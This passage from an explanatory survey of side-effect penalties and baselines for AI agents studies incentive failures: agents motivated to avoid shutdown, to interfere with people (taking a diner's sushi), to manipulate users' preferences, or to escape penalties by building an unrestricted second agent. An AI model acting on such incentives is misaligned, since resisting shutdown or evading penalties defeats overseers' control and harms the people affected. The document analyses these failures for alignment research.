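A path-specific agent behaves differently from one that tries to keep $Z$ constant when something changes $Z$ anyway. In the example of the person standing on the short path to the ice cream, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a path-specific agent that took a random action a tenth of the time and so occasionally pushed the person into the river by accident. When this cleared the path, the agent left the person in the river and took the path to the ice cream. An agent penalized for any change in the person's position would have had a reason to put the person back,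 but also a reason to stop them from walking away by themselves, and the path-specific agent has neither.

The designer can estimate how $Z$ would develop by default by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or assuming that $Z$ keeps its present value. The third method differs from a starting-state baseline because the agent updates the value at each decision. In the simulated recommendation system, all three methods slowed the change in users' tastes by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But in general, experiments can't identify the relevant effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

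### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective does not penalize influence the agent has no reason to seek. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates control incentives with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, which affects the results. If putting the lecture online also emptied a nearby café, the café could go out of business even though the lecturer had no incentive to control its income.

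A path-specific objective treats a user's tastes as it treats the café. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, *stability*, which holds if actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. Tastes in their simulation were not stable, and they changed faster when the recommendations were good, because an accurate system showed users the same topics more often. The content that most interests someone might also radicalize them, and the objective would not penalize showing it. Proving that a system is stable seems hard, although a single example can prove that it is unstable.

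In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) group the two 2022 methods together because both judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the system. They show that this can still reward unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would be miserable if he became one. Without the assistant, he would keep this ambition, so an assistant judged by it will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he comes to hate it. The assistant gains nothing by changing his preferences, but its actions still change them.

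A designer could forbid such changes by requiring people's preferences to develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined in 2024, doing nothing was the only policy that both met this requirement and counted as optimal. They also tried a weaker rule, which allows influence if every version of the person, before and after the change, rates the result at least as highly as inaction. This rule could permit the influence of a good teacher or therapist. But in another of their examples, a man hates conspiracy theories until a system shows him enough of them, after which he wants nothing else. The two versions of him disagree about every recommendation, so the system again has to do nothing.

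## Whether one baseline can avoid interference and still detect every effect

Each of the three baselines has a different weakness. The table compares them in a deterministic world.

| Baseline | Rewards interference | Rewards undoing the task | Detects delayed effects | Depends on elapsed time | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | For some tasks | Yes, when they arrive | No | No |
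| Inaction | No | Yes | Yes, when they arrive | Yes | Yes, from the start to the present |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Only with rollouts | No | For one step, or many with rollouts |

Agents with the starting-state baseline left the rescued vase off the conveyor belt, because the vase was whole at the start. But in a room where nothing moves by itself, this baseline is the same as the inaction baseline, so a robot that earns a single reward for moving a chair to a table may gain by moving it back.

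### Relying on the task reward

In a July 2020 post on baselines, Krakovna argued that designers want an agent to offset some of its effects. An agent leaving for the store should close the door behind it, because it opened the door only to get out and strangers could walk in. But an agent whose task was to save a vase from a conveyor belt should not put the vase back on the belt afterward, because that would undo the purpose of the task.

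Krakovna proposed using the inaction baseline, which encourages both kinds of offsetting, and relying on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing the task's results. A designer cannot list everything an agent should not do, but already has to specify what it should do. The reward should therefore cover every state in which the task remains done, not only the moment of success. In the vase example, the agent would earn a reward of 1 at each step while the vase is whole.

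The four-state model of the belt shows when this works. If the penalty counts all differences, a rescued vase adds $\beta/2$ to the penalty at every step after it would have broken. Suppose the agent earns $\rho$ per step for an intact vase. Letting the vase break would avoid a penalty of $\beta/2$ but lose a reward of $\rho$ at each later step, so the agent keeps the vase safe only if $\rho$ exceeds $\beta/2$. If $\rho = 1$, this holds for any weight $\beta$ below 2.

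At higher weights, the agent never rescues the vase. A designer would notice this failure while tuning the weight. But with a single reward for the rescue, the agent could collect the reward and then let the vase break, and a designer who looked only at the reward would think the agent had succeeded.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this proposal:

- Events after the task is done can still have harmful side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for these. For example, an agent that earns a reward for every step a vase survives might lock everyone out of the room.
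- Many tasks have no state in which they are done. The controller of a chemical plant, for instance, may earn reward continuously in proportion to the plant's output.
- An agent that goes on earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being shut down. At 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying on is worth up to 100.

The designer may be able to partly solve the shutdown problem by giving the agent, at shutdown, the reward it would have earned if the vase had stayed whole forever. Shutdown would then not reduce the agent's reward, but someone would have to judge whether the vase was likely to survive. The other two objections seem harder to answer, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and needs a new baseline.

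One proposal is to build the baseline from a causal graph, a diagram of which parts of the world influence which others. The agent would leave alone whatever the goal state causes, such as the vase remaining whole, and could undo anything else. It could close the open door, which helped bring about the goal but did not result from it. This works only for tasks with a goal state and a known graph. It would also protect unwanted results. If a robot delivered a parcel in front of a fire exit, it would have to leave the exit blocked, because the blockage resulted from the delivery.

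### Restarted and sampled baselines

If the designer cannot write a reward for every state in which the task is done, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns task reward. The penalty then compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing after its last reward. A newsletter summary described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself. Krakovna corrected this because a fixed state would again be a starting-state baseline.

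Restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward handles both examples. The agent earns its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so from then on the vase is safe in the comparison world, and putting it back would bring a penalty. On the way to the store, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so it still has a reason to close the door.

The method requires rewards to be rare, with none for partial progress. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise inaction baseline. The method also requires rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent could leave the door open and reach the store before the wind knocked over the vase, and the restart would cancel the penalty.

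Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the result with doing nothing for the same number of steps. The agent has an incentive to offset its effects within that window, which is useful when it should close a door it opened. It has no reason to reverse changes made before the window, but the comparison misses any harm that arrives after it. The designer has to choose a window long enough to cover most delayed harm, and detecting damage from a slow leak takes a longer window than detecting damage from a falling vase.

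Krakovna also proposed two ways to stop the inaction baseline from depending on elapsed time. One is to simulate the future in which the agent does nothing, pick one state from it at random, and use that state as the baseline throughout. This seems to bring interference back. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the human would eat the sushi at step 4, and every step is equally likely to supply the baseline. The sushi is still on the belt in 3 of the 20 possible baselines. Letting the human eat therefore adds an average penalty of $\frac{3}{20} \times \frac{1}{2}\beta = 0.075\beta$ at every step after the meal. If the measure is undiscounted and counts only losses, taking the dish adds no penalty, so the agent gains by taking it.

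Counting all differences would prevent interference here, because taking the dish would add $0.425\beta$ per step. But if the meal came late enough that more than half of the possible baselines preceded it, the agent would again do better by interfering.

The alternative is to apply a single penalty at the start of the episode. The agent picks a random number of steps, simulates both following its policy and doing nothing for that long, and compares the results. The meal then happens in both simulations or in neither, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, the agent needs a complete model of the world, whereas the other baselines require only a prediction of what follows a noop. A reader also pointed out that the penalty would depend on the agent's entire policy, which makes standard learning methods harder to apply. The dependence on time was removed to make those methods easier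 to apply.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

All these variants assume that doing nothing is a sensible reference. That assumption fails for an agent driving a car, because doing nothing leads to a crash, which then becomes the reference state.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts write a safe default policy by hand, but warn that this takes a long time and is not always possible. For a car on a winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, though they note that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

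A good default policy would fix more problems than the crash. Suppose it follows the road and stops at red lights. In the example of the pedestrian at the light, the car in the stepwise baseline would then stop, so the agent would receive a penalty for driving on but not for braking. The rollout from the moment of acceleration would also end with the car stopping, so the agent would no longer receive a penalty for setting off. But the designer has to know a good deal about driving to write this policy, and the agent receives no penalty for harm the policy would also cause, such as splashing cyclists.

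In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the noop at each step. This policy would represent what normally happens, and the penalized agent would improve on it. Training saves the work of writing rules, but the weaker policy can learn bad habits. If it learned from the task reward alone, it might break vases to save time, and the baseline would contain broken vases. Turner reported no experiments on this idea.

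### Comparing with the present state

Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the agent could compare each possible next state with the current state. Hitting a pedestrian would then count as a larger change than braking, whatever the car would do by default.

This baseline has many of the properties designers want. It needs no simulator and does not depend on elapsed time. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the penalty comes when the vase breaks, so the agent has a reason to take the vase off. For the same reason, the agent would close the door and stop at the light. It gains nothing by putting a rescued vase back, because the breakage would add a new penalty.

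It counts every change, whoever causes it, so it detects all of these effects but also rewards interference. In the four-state model, the penalty is $\beta/2$ when the human eats the sushi. Taking the dish off the belt adds no penalty if the measure is undiscounted relative reachability, so the agent gains $\beta/2$ by taking it. The starting-state baseline creates the same incentive, but the gain is larger there over a long episode because that baseline adds a penalty at every step after the meal.

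Turner liked the idea but objected that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent is running in the present state. adamShimi had expected that accepting shutdown would have the least impact.

adamShimi also wondered whether an impact measure should judge the baseline, since the default outcome is sometimes good and sometimes terrible. Krakovna answered, in line with the paper on future tasks, that the baseline represents only what happens by default. To specify what *should* happen, people would have to supply information about each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

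That reply is convincing when people add an agent to a world that runs without it, but less so when the agent has taken over somebody's job. If nobody had deployed the driving agent, a human would probably be driving, and the car would not crash. The problem in this case comes from treating "the agent does nothing" as equivalent to "there is no agent", and correcting it requires a model of what the human would have done.

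### Agents that gain by restricting themselves

Stuart Armstrong's objection that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time applies to more than the red light. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. Penalties based on attainable utility can make an agent time-inconsistent because they depend on what it could do, including things it will never want to do.

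Suppose a robot starts ten steps from a lever and has to work for a long time at a bench two steps from it. One of the goals in the penalty is to pull the lever, which is worth $\gamma^n$ from $n$ steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this goal is worth 0.35 at the start and 0.81 at the bench. If the penalty counts all differences from the inaction baseline, the lever goal adds $0.46\beta$ at every step of work, even though the robot never touches the lever.

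Suppose the robot can fit its own arm with a lock that takes eight steps to open. At the bench, it would then need ten steps to pull the lever, so the goal would again be worth 0.35 and the penalty would disappear. The robot would give up reward to be able to lock its arm.

The starting-state baseline has the same effect, because it also places the robot ten steps from the lever. With the stepwise inaction baseline, walking to the bench and walking back each add $0.46\beta$ in total. Permanently disabling the arm would add $0.35\beta$ once and remove the penalty for both walks. The argument therefore applies to all three baselines.

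Whether the robot has a reason to lock its arm depends partly on the deviation measure. If the measure counts only losses, the robot gets no penalty for being close to the lever under the starting-state or inaction baseline, so it has no reason to lock its arm. Under the stepwise baseline, the walk back still counts as a loss, so the robot still has a reason to lock its arm.

One can dispute the word "inconsistent". If we model the lock as part of the world's state, the robot prefers states in which its arm is locked, and its preferences do not change over time. The robot behaves the same way under either description.

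Naiff and Goel describe a more dangerous possibility than a robot locking its own arm, in which the agent builds a second agent that has no such restrictions. A penalty on increases in the first agent's abilities may not cover what the second can do. They report that a penalty on decreases does not have this weakness. The designer faces another difficult choice, because the penalty on increases was the one that stopped agents from disabling their off-switch.

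A proposed improvement to rollouts creates a more ordinary inconsistency, in which an agent can make a plan and later abandon it. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction rollouts treat an agent that jumps as if it could do nothing about landing, and they suggest that the rollout after an action should follow the agent's current policy instead. In the door example, an agent that plans to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it, so it benefits from making that plan. But once the agent is outside, it can no longer be penalized for opening the door. The vase will break by default, and the agent reaches the store sooner if it walks on. An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step would therefore leave the door open.

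### Learning from how people have arranged the world

An agent could look for evidence of what people want, rather than for a neutral reference state. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues assumed that people have already arranged the starting state to suit themselves. If a vase is still whole in a busy room, people have probably taken care to walk around it, and the agent can infer that it should do the same.

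Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference in changing environments because it uses the starting state as a baseline. They did not test it. In their paper on future tasks, they added that the method means more work for the designer, who has to supply a set of features that describe the state.

Whether the expectation is right probably depends on what the agent infers. The sushi on the belt is uneaten, so an agent might conclude that people like uneaten sushi. If it had a good model of why someone put the sushi there, it might instead conclude that people want the sushi to reach the customer. The starting state alone is compatible with both conclusions.

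*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that what happens without an agent is also evidence of people's preferences, because people keep improving their surroundings. In the paper's 48-by-48 gridworld, each square is a possible state of the world. States near one particular square are best, and at each step people move the world one square closer to it with probability 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value without an agent is about 7.8, compared with about 4.1 if the world stayed in its starting state forever.

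The paper treats any result below the no-agent value as detrimental. It measures how bad the result is by how far it falls from that value towards the value of a history unrelated to what people want, which is zero in this gridworld. An agent that kept the world exactly as it found it would fall 47% of the way, destroying 47% of the value.

In the comments on the 2020 post, Krakovna suggested using learned preferences as weights in the deviation measure, so that states in which pigeons or cats are alive could count for more. The preferences would then not have to determine the baseline, which could still change with the world. The agent would learn from the starting state which losses matter without having a reason to preserve that state.

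### Do-nothing comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still compares an agent's behaviour with inaction, but often for purposes other than penalizing side effects in gridworlds. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an assistant that stays open to correction and shutdown. It maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: deference to a human, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and task success. The weights are far enough apart that the four safety terms outweigh task success.

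The low-impact term is a form of attainable utility for an agent that cannot observe everything. It compares what the assistant expects a set of other goals to be worth before and after its action. The reference is an imaginary action defined to leave the world unchanged, so the baseline is in effect the present state. Turner's objection about shutdown would apply if the low-impact term were the only one, but in this design the deference term has a much larger weight, and Nayebi proves that in a single round the assistant always waits for human approval.

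The paper extends the design to many rounds, where other things can change between actions. If the baseline still assumes the world stays unchanged, the low-impact term would penalize the assistant for a meal it merely allowed to happen, giving it a reason to propose taking the sushi away. The human could refuse, so this is less worrying than the same incentive in an agent that acts alone.

In 2025, Tong and colleagues used the stepwise inaction baseline. They estimated the values of each action and of inaction using a rule that can raise an estimate but never lower it. This is harmless in their gridworlds, where each action has only one possible result. If results were random, the estimates would reflect the best outcome so far. An action that breaks a vase half the time could then go unpenalized once the agent had seen the vase survive.

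*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm a decision does to a person as how much better off that person would have been had the AI made a default decision instead. It shows that an observer can use an AI's behaviour to estimate, within limits, how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause. The paper does not subtract this harm from a reward.

This definition gives sensible answers in the sushi example. Letting the person eat causes no harm, because the person would have eaten by default, and taking the dish away harms someone who wanted lunch. The definition distinguishes these cases because it measures the person's welfare, which someone has to record, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility measure only what the agent could still do. But the definition depends on the default as much as an impact penalty does. If a driving agent's default decision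 leads to a crash that injures the passenger, the agent does no harm under this definition when it causes the same injury in another way.
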